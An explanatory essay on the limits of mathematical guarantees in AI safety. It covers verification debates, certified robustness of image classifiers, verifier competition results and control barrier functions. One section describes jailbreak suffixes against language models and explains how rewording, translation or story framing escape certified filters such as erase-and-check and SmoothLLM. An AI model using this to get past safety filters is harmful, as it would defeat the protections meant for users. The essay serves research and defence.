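# What mathematical guarantees in AI safety papers actually certify

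## From a theorem to a claim about safety

A mathematical guarantee is a proved statement that if certain listed assumptions hold, then a mathematical object has a certain property. Researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from doing harm, publish guarantees of many kinds, such as that small changes to an image cannot alter a classifier's answer, that a machine stays inside a safe region, or that a program matches its formal description. A few researchers hope eventually to prove whole AI systems safe. None of these proofs shows that its assumptions hold for a real system, such as a robot in a building. People have to find out whether they do by measuring, testing and arguing.

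Suppose the makers of a warehouse robot announce a proof that it never exceeds 1.5 metres per second. They proved this only for a system model, a mathematical description of the robot and its surroundings. In the model, the floor is level, the wheels never slip, and each wheel has a radius r of exactly 0.10 metres, so the robot's speed is v = rω, where ω is the turning rate of the wheels in radians per second. The specification, a formal statement of which behaviour is acceptable, is that v ≤ 1.5 at all times. The makers proved that the control program never lets ω rise above 15, so v never exceeds 0.10 × 15 = 1.5. The written proof is a certificate, which other people can check for themselves.

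The theorem is true, but a manager needs several more premises to determine whether people can safely walk the aisles. Five checks identify those premises.

### Five checks on one robot

*Does the model match reality?* Suppose a mechanic fits thicker tyres, with a radius of 0.11 metres. The program still holds ω at 15, but the robot now travels at 1.65 metres per second. The theorem is still true, but it describes a robot with smaller wheels. *The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) gives a more serious example. On October 5, 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland signalled a large Soviet missile attack. The moon had risen and was reflecting the radar, which the designers had not allowed for. Smith argued that a proof of the program's correctness would not have helped, because such proofs connect a program to a model, and nobody had a theory of how the model connects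 to the world.

The certified property, speed, is also different from the harm the manager fears. A 300-kilogram robot moving at the permitted 1.5 metres per second has about 340 joules of kinetic energy, and about 1,010 joules when it carries 600 kilograms of stock. It can crush a foot even when moving very slowly. The makers chose speed because they could write it as an inequality, which is a common reason for choosing a property. Researchers at the workshop behind *Science of Safe AI* (2025) found no single definition of safety. Their examples ranged from a car that "never drives above the speed limit" to the hope that "bad things do not happen", and the first is far easier to handle with formal methods.

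A proof may show that a property holds in every case or only on average. The robot's makers proved that theirs holds at every moment of every run of the model. Many AI papers use similar wording but prove something weaker.

The fourth check, which is easy to forget, is whether the system that runs is the one the proof covers. The makers may have analysed version 2.3 of the program and treated its numbers as exact, while the robot in the aisle runs version 2.4 on a chip that rounds.

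*Does the proved part cover the whole system?* The proof covers only the drive program, not the lifting arm, the route planner, or the joystick that lets a worker bypass the drive program and steer by hand. Smith was scornful about partial proofs of this kind, and saw no gain in showing that one part of a badly designed system is sound. That seems too harsh here, because ruling out one cause of injury is useful as long as nobody assumes the other causes have been ruled out too.

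### Four forms of guarantee

For the third check, suppose the robot makes 10,000 trips and its top speed is recorded on each. A guarantee about a speed limit of 1.5 metres per second can take four forms, and the last column gives a record compatible with each.

| Form | Guarantee | A compatible record of 10,000 trips |
|---|---|---|
| Every case | Top speed is at most 1.5 on every trip | No trip above 1.5 |
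| With probability at least 0.99 | Each trip has at least a 99% chance of staying within 1.5 | About 100 trips above 1.5, at any speed |
| On average | The mean top speed is at most 1.5 | 9,000 trips at 1.0 and 1,000 trips at 6.0 |
| In the limit | Top speed on trip n approaches 1.5 as n grows | All 10,000 trips above 1.5 |

A 0.99 probability of staying within the speed limit on each trip gives much weaker assurance over many trips. If trips are independent, the chance of 100 trips without a violation is 0.99^100, or about 37%. It also matters whether the probability applies to each robot or to a trip chosen at random from the whole fleet. If 100 robots make the same number of trips, one could speed on every trip and the other 99 on none, and a randomly chosen trip would still be within the limit 99% of the time.

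A bound on the average allows a few terrible trips, as in the table, or many mild violations. For example, 9,900 trips at 1.51 metres per second and 100 at 0.51 also have a mean of exactly 1.5. A theorem about the limit that gives no rate of convergence rules out nothing in any finite number of trips. A theorem with a rate rules out more, but if the excess on trip n is at most 50/n, the robot may still reach 6.5 metres per second on its tenth trip, 2.0 on its hundredth and 1.505 on its ten-thousandth.

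Researchers have practical reasons for choosing the weaker forms. According to *Science of Safe AI*, formal verification, which proves that a property holds in every case, scales badly and often cannot handle properties that depend on meaning. Statistical methods suit uncertain systems better but yield only probabilistic guarantees. A 99% guarantee about the actual warehouse floor may well be more useful to the manager than an absolute guarantee about an imaginary one.

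### The older quarrel over proofs of programs

Decades before AI safety was a field, computer scientists were arguing over the gap between proofs and the real world in program verification, the attempt to prove that a program meets its specification. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) predicted that verification would fail. They argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem because colleagues read the proof, retell it, reuse it and catch its errors. Mistakes can survive even this process. Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour conjecture stood for eleven years before Heawood found the flaw. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued that nobody would read a 20,000-line verification of a 300-line program, so nobody would have grounds to believe it.

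That part has not held up. The three authors called fully automated verifiers "out of the question" and thought that no real-life program would ever pass one. By 2009 a team had verified seL4, the 8,700-line core of an operating system. According to Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, the verification took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. A computer can check such a proof, which solves the problem of finding people to read it. Helwer (2026), in *The changing role of finite-state model checking*, also describes "fairly astonishing improvements" in automated theorem proving over the summer of 2026. Engineers used to settle for partial checks because full proof took so much more work, and Helwer thinks the difference may no longer justify that choice.

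De Millo and colleagues' other argument has held up much better. People's requirements are informal and programs are formal, so getting from one to the other takes an informal step. In the warehouse, somebody decided that "safe to walk near" meant v ≤ 1.5. De Millo and colleagues imagined a verifier printing "VERIFIED". The programmer would then know that the program was formally correct, but not within what limits it would work or what would happen beyond them. They feared that belief in the proof would lead engineers to remove safeguards, such as the warehouse robot's bumper switch, and called this the Titanic effect. Their example was Euclid, a programming language whose designers made no special provision for handling errors because they expected every Euclid program to come with a proof. They also saw no reason to think that a verification carries over to a program that differs by even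 one line, which is the strictest form of the fourth check.

Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist who answered them in print that year, later gave a fair verdict in a note on his *Letter to the Editor*. He credited the paper with excellent observations, but complained that it offered a choice between engineering that ignores verification and a fantasy of verification that only its most naive proponents held. (There were, he admitted, quite a few of those.)

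In *Program verification* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer argued that an algorithm is suited to deductive proof because it is a logical structure. A program running on a machine, however, is part of a causal process, and he argued that a completely reliable method of guaranteeing what it will do "is not even a theoretical possibility". In *Editorial Process Verification* (1989), Ardis, Basili, Gerhart and seven colleagues objected that he was attacking a straw man, since the field had never promised an absolute guarantee about hardware. Fetzer replied in print that absolute verification is conclusive but does not apply to physical systems, while relative verification applies to them but is not conclusive.

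The logician Jon Barwise pointed out that the gap between a mathematical model and the thing it models runs through all applied mathematics. In *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989), he called the failure to distinguish the two the "Fallacy of Identification". He thought models of computers were rather good, and that a genuine proof about a program was therefore usually a reliable sign of how it would run. He worried about whether a whole computer system would do its job, because that depends on its surroundings and users, which he considered much harder to model than the solar system.

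### Rabin's "provably secure" encryption

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with advanced AI, applied the argument to AI in 2013. MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* draws its warning from cryptography.

In 1979 Michael Rabin published an encryption scheme. The user picks two secret prime numbers and publishes their product n. To encrypt a number m, a sender squares it and keeps the remainder after division by n. To decrypt, the user finds a square root in this arithmetic of remainders, which is easy with the two primes. Rabin proved that anyone else who could find these square roots efficiently could also factor n. Factoring large numbers appears to be very hard, so people called the scheme "provably secure".

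The first problem is that nobody has proved that factoring is hard. Ron Rivest, one of the inventors of the RSA cryptosystem, noticed the second, which is that an attacker can factor n by tricking the user into decrypting a message of the attacker's choosing. If n = 77, the attacker can pick 10, square it to get 100, divide by 77 to get the remainder 23, and ask the user to decrypt 23. Four numbers below 77 have squares that leave remainder 23: 10, 32, 45 and 67. Suppose the user sends back 32. The attacker subtracts 10 to get 22, then computes the largest number that divides both 22 and 77. It is 11, so 77 = 7 × 11. An answer of 45 also works, but after 10 or 67 the attacker has to try again. Rabin had proved that anyone who can extract square roots can factor n, and the attack uses that proof by getting the user to extract them. The theorem was still true, but its threat model, the set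 of attacks that a guarantee covers, did not include this one.

MIRI also mentions attacks that exploit a computer's power consumption or radiation, which security proofs usually leave out. The third problem it raises is that proofs can be wrong. In 2007 cryptographers published a signature scheme called OMS with a four-page security proof. Two years later others broke the scheme, and the proof proved to have an error.

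The five checks do not cover that last possibility, and how often it arises is uncertain. Gwern's *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* found little evidence beyond anecdotes, but in these, flawed proofs of true results seem much more common than false theorems. When Olga Taussky-Todd spent three years correcting David Hilbert's papers for a collected edition, she could repair all but one without major changes to the theorems. Checking proofs by computer reduces the risk further. For most guarantees, then, there is more reason to doubt the assumptions than the proof.

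MIRI concluded that nobody could build an AI that was "provably friendly" in the strongest sense, but it still wanted proofs. It summarized its view as "If we prove it correct, it might work", and added that without a proof the AI definitely would not work.

### When rough assumptions are good enough

Every model is a little wrong, but a theorem's assumptions usually don't have to hold exactly for it to be useful. According to Barwise, if the assumptions are close to the facts and the world is "continuous enough", the conclusions will also be close to the facts. With the thicker tyres, for example, a wheel 10% too large makes the robot 10% too fast. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, makes the same defence using Newton's laws, which fail for electrons and black holes but were accurate enough to land a man on the moon.

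Software is often not continuous. Suppose the robot's wheel sensor reports speed as a whole number from 0 to 255, with 250 standing for 1.5 metres per second, while the model allows numbers of any size. If a slope that the model leaves out pushes the robot 3% over the limit, the reading should be 257 but wraps around to 1. The program then treats the robot as almost stationary and applies full power, so a 3% excess in speed has removed the speed limit. De Millo and colleagues had this kind of failure in mind when they called programs "jagged and full of holes and caverns".

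Software can fail abruptly when conditions change slightly, which is at least as serious a problem for testing as for proof. Paulson compares testing software to test-driving a car that handles beautifully but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it. Testing can miss such a failure because it tries only a sample of cases, whereas a proof covers every case in the model, so the only remaining doubts are about the model and the other premises.

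Suppose the manager is 95% confident of each of four premises: the model fits, the property matches the harm, the proved program is the one running, and nothing important lies outside the proof. The chance that at least one premise fails is at most 4 × 5% = 20%, so the manager can be at least 80% confident that the robot is safe in the intended sense. The figure could be higher, because the robot may be safe even if a premise fails. But if the manager was already 90% confident that the robot was safe, the proof adds little until somebody tests the premises.

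Paulson reports that the developers of seL4, a formally verified kernel, still test code that the proof assumes is correct, configurations it does not cover, whether the verified functions do what people intended, timing, and how the kernel works with other software. Encouragingly, researchers who looked for bugs in CompCert, a largely verified compiler, found them in the unverified parts.

### Overstatement

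An overstatement is a claim in a title, abstract, conclusion or announcement that is stronger than the theorem with its assumptions. The robot's makers proved that the program never commands a turning rate above 15 radians per second. "The robot never exceeds 1.5 metres per second" overstates this result because it omits the assumptions about the wheels and the floor. "Provably safe warehouse robots" overstates it further because it also omits the property that was proved.

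Complaints about overclaiming in formal verification go back decades. According to Barwise, John Dobson and Brian Randell accused proponents of program verification of overselling it in 1989. The same year, Avra Cohn criticised claims that exaggerated what researchers had verified, in work that Paulson recalls with approval. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, likes formal verification but still sees many papers that "substantially over-claim". Often, a claim is repeated without its qualification. Tony Hoare, a founder of program verification, wrote that all the consequences of executing a program "in any given environment" can in principle be found out from its text. Barwise quoted the sentence without those four words, and a reader wrote in to restore them.

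To identify overstatement, the following sections compare the boldest public wording of each result with its theorem and note which of the five checks the wording leaves out. A narrow theorem with a narrow title passes, but a title that omits the theorem's assumptions is an overstatement even if the paper lists them deep in the text.

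## Certified robustness: no change of output within a radius

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. Modern classifiers are accurate on ordinary photographs, but a very slight, deliberate change to the picture can usually make them wrong. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi, 2022) reproduces a well-known case in which a neural network classified a photograph of a panda as a gibbon after someone added noise too faint for a person to see. Stickers on a stop sign have also misled networks, though they would not confuse any driver. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples.

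For years researchers published defences that stopped the attacks known at the time, and others then broke most of them with better attacks. With certified robustness, researchers can avoid this cycle by proving that no change below a certain size, called the certified radius, can alter the classifier's answer for a given picture.

The proof requires a measure of the size of a change. A computer stores a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels as 150,528 numbers, three per pixel. Each number ranges from 0 to 255, and researchers usually divide it by 255 to get a scale from 0 to 1. The L2 size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all these numbers. The L-infinity size is the largest change to any single number. Brightening the whole picture by one level, or 1/255, has an L-infinity size of about 0.004 and an L2 size of about 1.5.

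### Randomized smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the standard result for a method that works with almost any classifier. The method replaces the original classifier, called the base classifier, with a smoothed one, which returns the class the base classifier gives most often when random noise is added to the picture.

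Suppose the picture shows a panda and the noise has a standard deviation σ of 0.5, which is very heavy on a scale from 0 to 1. Certification then takes four steps:

1. Run the base classifier on 100 noisy copies and note the most common answer, here "panda".
2. Run it on 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count the votes for "panda". Suppose there are 90,300.
3. Calculate a lower bound on p_A, the true probability that a noisy copy comes out as "panda". A standard formula gives 0.90, and bounds calculated this way are too high at most 0.1% of the time.
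4. Calculate an upper bound on p_B, the probability of the runner-up. All the probabilities add up to 1, so p_B is at most 0.10. Then put both bounds into the formula for the radius:

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a fraction p of the area to its left. It is 0 for p = 0.5, 1.28 for p = 0.9 and −1.28 for p = 0.1. The radius is therefore 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64. The smoothed classifier outputs "panda" for every picture within an L2 distance of 0.64 from the original.

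The proof works because an attacker who changes the picture shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. The cloud is wide, so a small shift leaves it mostly overlapping its old position, and the vote cannot change much. Cohen and colleagues showed that, among base classifiers that answer "panda" for 90% of the noisy copies, the most vulnerable has a straight boundary between the classes, at right angles to the shift. With that classifier, a shift of 0.32 reduces the share of "panda" votes to 74%, and a shift of 0.64 reduces it to exactly half. The theorem assumes nothing about the base classifier except its vote shares, so it applies to networks of any size. Cohen and colleagues also proved that the vote shares alone cannot guarantee a larger radius.

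A radius of 0.64 is small. It allows a change of about 0.42 grey levels to each of the 150,528 values, or about 16 levels to each of only 100 values, or 163 levels to a single value. Brightening the whole picture by three grey levels, which few people would notice, has an L2 size of about 4.6. That is about seven times the certified radius, so the certificate does not cover it.

More noise allows a larger radius but makes pictures harder to recognise, and researchers have usually had to pick one noise level for all pictures. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) uses a second smoothed network to choose the level for each picture. The certified radius is then the smaller of the radius for the noise choice and the radius for the classification, and the two chances of error add up. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, this improved certified accuracy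 by a relative 15.6% to 20% over earlier methods of the same kind, at radii from 0.5 to 1.0.

The theorem covers every case inside the radius, but the radius is estimated from a random sample. If somebody certifies 10,000 pictures, they should expect up to ten of the radii to be too large. The theorem also applies to an ideal vote over infinitely many noisy copies, which no computer can take. The actual program uses a limited number of copies and abstains when the vote is close. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker can exploit this, because a change slightly smaller than the radius may bring the vote near a tie and make the program abstain.

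Taking so many votes is slow. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one picture from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of this work by running the network once, approximating its response to noise with a simpler formula, and sampling votes from the approximation. This is much faster, but it raises the fourth of the five checks, whether the proof is about the system that runs. A lower bound on the approximation's votes is a lower bound on the network's votes only if someone also bounds the approximation's error.

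### Bounds without random votes

Interval bound propagation replaces each number in the network's calculation with a range. If a pixel value can lie anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, the method computes the lowest and highest values that each neuron in the first layer can take. It uses those ranges to compute ranges for the second layer, and so on up to the final scores. If the lowest possible score for "panda" is above the highest possible score for every other class, no permitted change to the image can alter the answer.

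The ranges are often much too wide. Suppose two neurons both copy the pixel value and a third subtracts one copy from the other. The true result is always 0, but the method treats the copies as unrelated and gets a range from −0.2 to 0.2. If the answer "panda" requires a result above −0.15, the method cannot certify it, although the true result always meets that requirement. Researchers therefore usually train networks to keep the ranges narrow, which lowers their accuracy.

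A complete verifier would settle this example by splitting the range of pixel values in two. For pixel values from 0.4 to 0.5, the range of the result is only −0.1 to 0.1, and the same holds from 0.5 to 0.6, so the answer is safe in both halves. Given enough time, a complete verifier either proves that the property holds or finds a counterexample, but the time needed can be enormous. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the problem is NP-complete for common kinds of network, which means nobody knows a method that is fast in all cases.

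Brau and colleagues build networks in which an input change of L2 size s changes the list of class scores by at most s, also in L2 size. The certified radius is then the top score's lead over the runner-up divided by √2. A lead of 0.9 gives a radius of 0.64 after one run of the network, with no random votes. It is difficult to train such a network to be accurate and have large leads.

Since 2020, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared verifiers on shared problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools on up to 3,373 problems in the main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with the AI coding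 tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

Many of these problems don't involve images. One long-standing set involves networks, with only 300 neurons each, that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. The task is to check whether they give the right advice throughout a range of situations. The competition also included an image network with 138 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), but most of the networks were far smaller. The two vision transformers in the competition, which use the same type of design as current language models, had about 70,000 parameters each and classified only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

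### How much researchers can certify

The usual measure is certified accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and whose certified radius covers the permitted change. The table shows how certified accuracy varies with the method and the size of that change.

| Pictures | Permitted change | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | L2, 0.5 | 67% | 49% | Cohen and colleagues, smoothing |
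| ImageNet | L2, 1.0 | 57% | 37% | Cohen and colleagues, smoothing |
| ImageNet | L2, 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% | LipNeXt |
| ImageNet | L2, 1.0 | 41.0% | 22.4% | LipNeXt |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.14 | 92.7% | 81.7% | LipNeXt |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.42 | 92.7% | 55.8% | LipNeXt |
| CIFAR-10 | Every value by 2 grey levels | 83.5% | 66.0% | Ladner and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | Every value by 8 grey levels | 57.2% | 35.5% | Ladner and colleagues |

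Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, trained networks of the kind that Brau and colleagues recommend, with up to two billion parameters. Their results are the best so far for certificates without random sampling, but smoothing still does better on ImageNet at larger radii. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, improved on Cohen and colleagues' smoothing figures, reaching 71% at a radius of 0.5 by using an image-generating model to remove the noise before classifying.

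The last two rows come from networks trained using interval bounds and then checked with α,β-CROWN. Even with 1,000 seconds per problem, the verifier failed to settle 2,994 of 60,000 problems across six such networks.

Most classifiers cannot be certified at all, so these are large improvements. But at a certified accuracy of 35.5%, almost two thirds of the test pictures have no certificate for the right answer, and the classifier's accuracy on unaltered pictures is also poor. Whether the certificates are worth the lost accuracy depends on how likely attacks are.

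### Certificates for wrong answers

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, argue that certificates may provide "more security theater than actual security". The radius is a bound on the distance to the nearest input that gets a different answer, whether or not the original answer is correct, though papers often describe it as the distance to the nearest adversarial example. If a network classifies a panda as a gibbon, a certificate may establish that it will also answer "gibbon" for every picture within the radius.

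An extreme case is a classifier that ignores its input and always favours the same class with probability 0.75. With σ = 0.5, the smoothing formula gives this useless classifier a radius of about 0.34 on every image.

Attackers can obtain such certificates on purpose. In *Breaking Certified Defenses*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) altered pictures so that certified classifiers gave wrong answers and certified them. The changes were hard for people to notice but large by the certificates' measure. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) uses the certified radius around an altered picture to measure the strength of an attack on a smoothed classifier.

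This doesn't invalidate the published accuracy figures, because certified accuracy counts only correct answers. A classifier that always gave the same answer would score about 0.1% on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Brau and colleagues agree that a certificate shows that an answer is stable, not that it is correct, and say no current method comes close to certifying correctness. The problem arises once a classifier is in use, because nobody then has the right answers to compare with.

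Even so, a certificate can be more informative than Cullen and colleagues suggest when they write that certificates do nothing to distinguish clean inputs from attacked ones. Suppose an operator knows that attackers can change a picture by at most 0.5, and a picture arrives that gets a certified radius of 0.64. Even without seeing the original, the operator knows that it lies within 0.5 of this picture, so the classifier would have given both the same answer. The answer may still be wrong, but not because of any tampering. Cullen and colleagues accept that answers stay constant if attackers respect the limit, but the operator has to find out whether they do, and the attackers in Ghiasi and colleagues' experiments did not.

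Their second theorem concerns certificates that use a different measure of size from the attacker. The panda certificate has an L2 radius of 0.64. Against an attacker with an L-infinity limit, who may change every value a little, it holds only up to 0.64 divided by the square root of 150,528, which is again 0.42 grey levels. In the other direction, a certificate for changes of up to eight grey levels per value covers L2 changes only up to 8/255, or about 0.03. Researchers do convert between measures this way, and according to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026), converted L2 guarantees have even produced state-of-the-art L-infinity results. But the conversion weakens the guarantee a lot, and neither measure suits rotated or shifted pictures, where a change that looks trivial alters thousands of values.

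Cullen and colleagues also warn that attackers can use certificates to learn where not to search. They recommend showing radii only to trusted users.

One objection to Cullen and colleagues' position is that partial protection is still protection. They agree, but fear that the word "guarantee" will lead people to neglect other defences, much as De Millo and colleagues feared that proofs would lead engineers to remove safeguards. Another objection is that certificates are still a research topic, for technical readers who can look after themselves. Cullen and colleagues answer that technical readers also need to understand the limits, and that others will rely on what those readers report.

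The first reply seems stronger than they allow, because a certificate rules out a whole class of attacks, including ones nobody has invented. The claim about complacency is plausible, but they cite no study of how people who use certified classifiers behave. Their complaint about wording is easier to check. Cohen and colleagues' paper has "certified adversarial robustness" in its title without a measure of size, which leaves out the threat model, though the first sentence of the abstract gives the measure.

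### Rounding errors and false proofs

The theorems behind certificates assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so a certificate can be wrong even when its theorem is true. Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found inputs for which a complete verifier had declared a network robust, although a permitted change altered the network's actual answer. Voráček and Hein (2023), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics*, constructed a case where smoothing certified a radius of 1.26, although an input only 0.8 away received a different answer.

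These researchers were looking for failures, so their results don't show how often false certificates arise by accident. Voráček and Hein proposed a fix, a version of smoothing that allows for rounding. It runs at nearly the same speed as standard smoothing and gave very similar certificates on the classifiers they tested.

VNN-COMP provides some evidence about ordinary use. For 2026, Ladner and colleagues counted one incorrect result for α,β-CROWN, 58 for nnenum and 94 for NeuralSAT. Five of the 13 tools, including Vibecheck, had none. Agate had 955, partly because of a late bug in how it wrote out counterexamples. The counts include missing counterexamples as well as false claims, so they overstate the number of false proofs.

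Some false proofs may also go undetected. The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, and they mark a claimed proof as wrong only if another tool produces a valid counterexample. If no tool finds one, a false proof earns full points. Some problem sets guard against this. One contains 50 problems with a known solution and 50 known to have none, and another contains counterexamples deliberately made hard to find.

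Rounding also affected the rules. In earlier years the organisers accepted counterexamples that broke the specification by a tiny amount, so one tool could receive points for proving a property and another for refuting it. In 2026 they required the input to meet the specification exactly and recorded borderline outputs separately. Ladner and colleagues concede that this is a compromise, because the program that checks the outputs also rounds.

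A verifier's verdict that a property holds is also weaker evidence than the term "verified" suggests, because most tools don't supply a proof that others can check. One tool, SobolBox, samples inputs and searches for the worst one, and its developer calls its positive verdicts "high-confidence but unsound". The organisers hope to eventually require checkable proofs, which are already normal for verifying ordinary software.

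### What counts as a small change to text

A small change is much harder to define for text than for pictures. Adding "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence, while a paraphrase can replace every word and keep the meaning. Researchers have to choose a set of permitted changes, and the certificate covers only that set.

safeNLP, one of the VNN-COMP problem sets, shows what the choice involves. It starts with medical questions and sentences in which people ask a chatbot whether it is human. Each sentence has variants, made by changing characters or words or by having a language model rephrase it. One network converts each variant into a list of 30 numbers, which a small classifier takes as input. For each sentence, verifiers must prove that the classifier gives the same answer everywhere in the smallest box around that sentence's variants.

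A successful proof covers the variants that the designers produced, but a new paraphrase may fall outside the box. The box may also contain points that correspond to no sentence, or to one with a different meaning. The proof covers only the small classifier, which has about 4,000 parameters, and not the much larger network that turned the sentences into numbers. It therefore also falls short on the fifth check, whether the proved part covers the whole system.

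The two best-known certified defences for large language models count edits instead of using such boxes. Both address jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to answer requests it should refuse. Some jailbreaks add a string of apparently meaningless text to a harmful request.

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) introduced erase-and-check, which uses a separate program, called a safety filter, to label prompts as harmful or safe. To guard against up to 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) added at the end of a prompt, erase-and-check runs the filter on the full prompt and then on versions with the last token erased, the last two erased, and so on up to 20. It rejects the prompt if the filter labels any of these 21 versions harmful. If an attacker has added 20 tokens or fewer, one of the versions is the original request, so erase-and-check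 always rejects the attacked prompt if the filter labels the original request harmful.

The proof is very simple and holds in every case, but it doesn't cover harmful requests that the filter fails to recognise even without extra tokens. An attacker can reword a request, translate it or present it as part of a story, which produces a new request rather than the old one with extra tokens. Certifying the filter against 2,000 extra tokens instead of 20 would not make it any better at recognising such requests. The paper's title refers to certifying "LLM safety", which overstates the theorem, although the abstract describes the guarantee accurately.

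Wider protection soon requires many more checks. If an attacker may insert up to three tokens anywhere in a prompt that ends up 30 tokens long, the filter must check 4,526 versions. Each extra version also gives the filter another chance to reject a harmless prompt.

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) adapted smoothing to language models in *SmoothLLM*. Their program makes several copies of a prompt, changes some characters at random in each, runs the language model on all of them and returns an answer that agrees with the majority. They had found that the meaningless strings used in jailbreaks usually stop working after a few such changes. If the changes to each copy independently have an 80% chance of disabling the attack, it fails on a majority of 11 copies about 98.8% of the time.

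Their guarantee depends on the assumption that an attack fails once a certain number of its characters have changed. This is reasonable for meaningless strings, but a persuasive request in plain English still makes sense with a few typing errors, and the guarantee then gives no protection. Cohen and colleagues' theorem needs no such assumption, since it covers every change within the radius.

The certificates that work for image networks have not carried over to large language models either. Brau and colleagues explain that attention, the central operation in these models, has no fixed limit on how fast its output can change with its input. Researchers have designed substitutes that do have a limit, but as of October 2026 Brau and colleagues knew of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of the older image networks.

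## Stability and barrier proofs: a system that stays in a safe region

A robustness certificate covers one answer to one input. A car or a robot keeps acting, and each action changes the situation it faces next, so engineers want proofs about whole runs. They take the methods for these proofs from control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with steering machines.

The proofs are about dynamical systems, which consist of a list of numbers, called the state, and a rule for how the state changes over time. For a car approaching an obstacle, the state might be its distance from the obstacle and its speed. The rule gives the rate of change of each number, which depends on the state and usually also on a control input, such as the force on the brake. A system's dimension is the number of numbers in its state, so the car example has dimension two.

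### Systems that settle

A Lyapunov function gives every state a value that is zero at a target state and positive everywhere else, and that always falls until the system reaches the target.

Suppose x is the difference between a room's temperature and the thermostat setting, and the heating makes it shrink at a rate equal to its size, so dx/dt = −x. Let V = x². Then dV/dt = 2x × (−x) = −2V, so V falls whenever it is above zero, and the room approaches the set temperature from any starting point. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) gives the general condition as dV/dt ≤ −γ(V), where γ is zero at zero and increases with V. This condition keeps V from levelling off above zero, and V cannot go below zero, so it approaches zero.

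This method is useful because it requires only checking an inequality at each state, not solving the system's equations, which is often impossible. For most systems the inequality holds only in some region around the target, so the proof must also show that the system cannot leave that region.

Small disturbances weaken the conclusion. If draughts can change the temperature at a rate of up to 0.1, V is guaranteed to fall only while x is more than 0.1 from zero. The proof then shows only that the room's temperature ends up within about 0.1 degrees of the setting.

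A stable system is not necessarily safe. If somebody sets the thermostat to 45°C, the same proof shows that the room will approach 45°C. A system can also do damage before it settles, as when a crane's load hits a wall before coming to rest in the right place. Stability is a kind of liveness in the distinction that Ames and colleagues use, which Leslie Lamport introduced in 1977. Safety means that bad things do not happen, and liveness means that good things eventually do.

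### Systems that stay within bounds

To prove safety in this sense, engineers use a control barrier function, h, which is zero or positive at the states they consider safe and negative at all others. At every state, some available control input must satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

where α is zero at zero and increases with h. The inequality lets h fall quickly when it is large but only slowly when it is small. At the edge of the safe set h is zero, so the inequality becomes dh/dt ≥ 0 and the system cannot cross. (The theorem also requires that h is not flat at the edge.) The mathematician Nagumo proved the version for the edge alone in the 1940s.

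Ames and colleagues extend the condition to the whole safe set, which lets engineers build a filter. Another controller, perhaps an unverified neural network, proposes an action, and the filter makes the smallest change needed to satisfy the inequality. In the mathematical model, the system then stays in the safe set at every moment of every run, which is a much stronger guarantee than a limit on average cost.

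### A braking car

Let d be a car's distance from a stationary obstacle, v its speed and a the rate at which it can brake. It needs v²/(2a) metres to stop, so a natural barrier function is the distance left over:

h = d − v²/(2a)

A car that is 50 metres from an obstacle, travelling at 20 metres per second and braking at 5 metres per second squared, needs 400/10 = 40 metres to stop, so the margin h is 10 metres. Under full braking, the distance to the obstacle and the stopping distance shrink at the same rate, so h stays at 10 metres. The driver can therefore always keep h from falling by braking fully, as the proof requires.

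With α(h) = h, the filter would already require braking of at least 2.5 metres per second squared in this situation. At 60 metres it would let the car hold its speed but not accelerate, and at 40 metres, where the margin is zero, it would require full braking.

If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 3.5 metres per second squared, its stopping distance is about 57 metres, so the true margin is about −7 metres. Even if the driver brakes fully at once, the car hits the obstacle at about 7 metres per second, or 25 kilometres per hour. On a dry road, a delay of half a second before the brakes act would use up the whole 10-metre margin. The theorem remains true in both cases, but it describes a car that brakes at 5 metres per second squared without delay.

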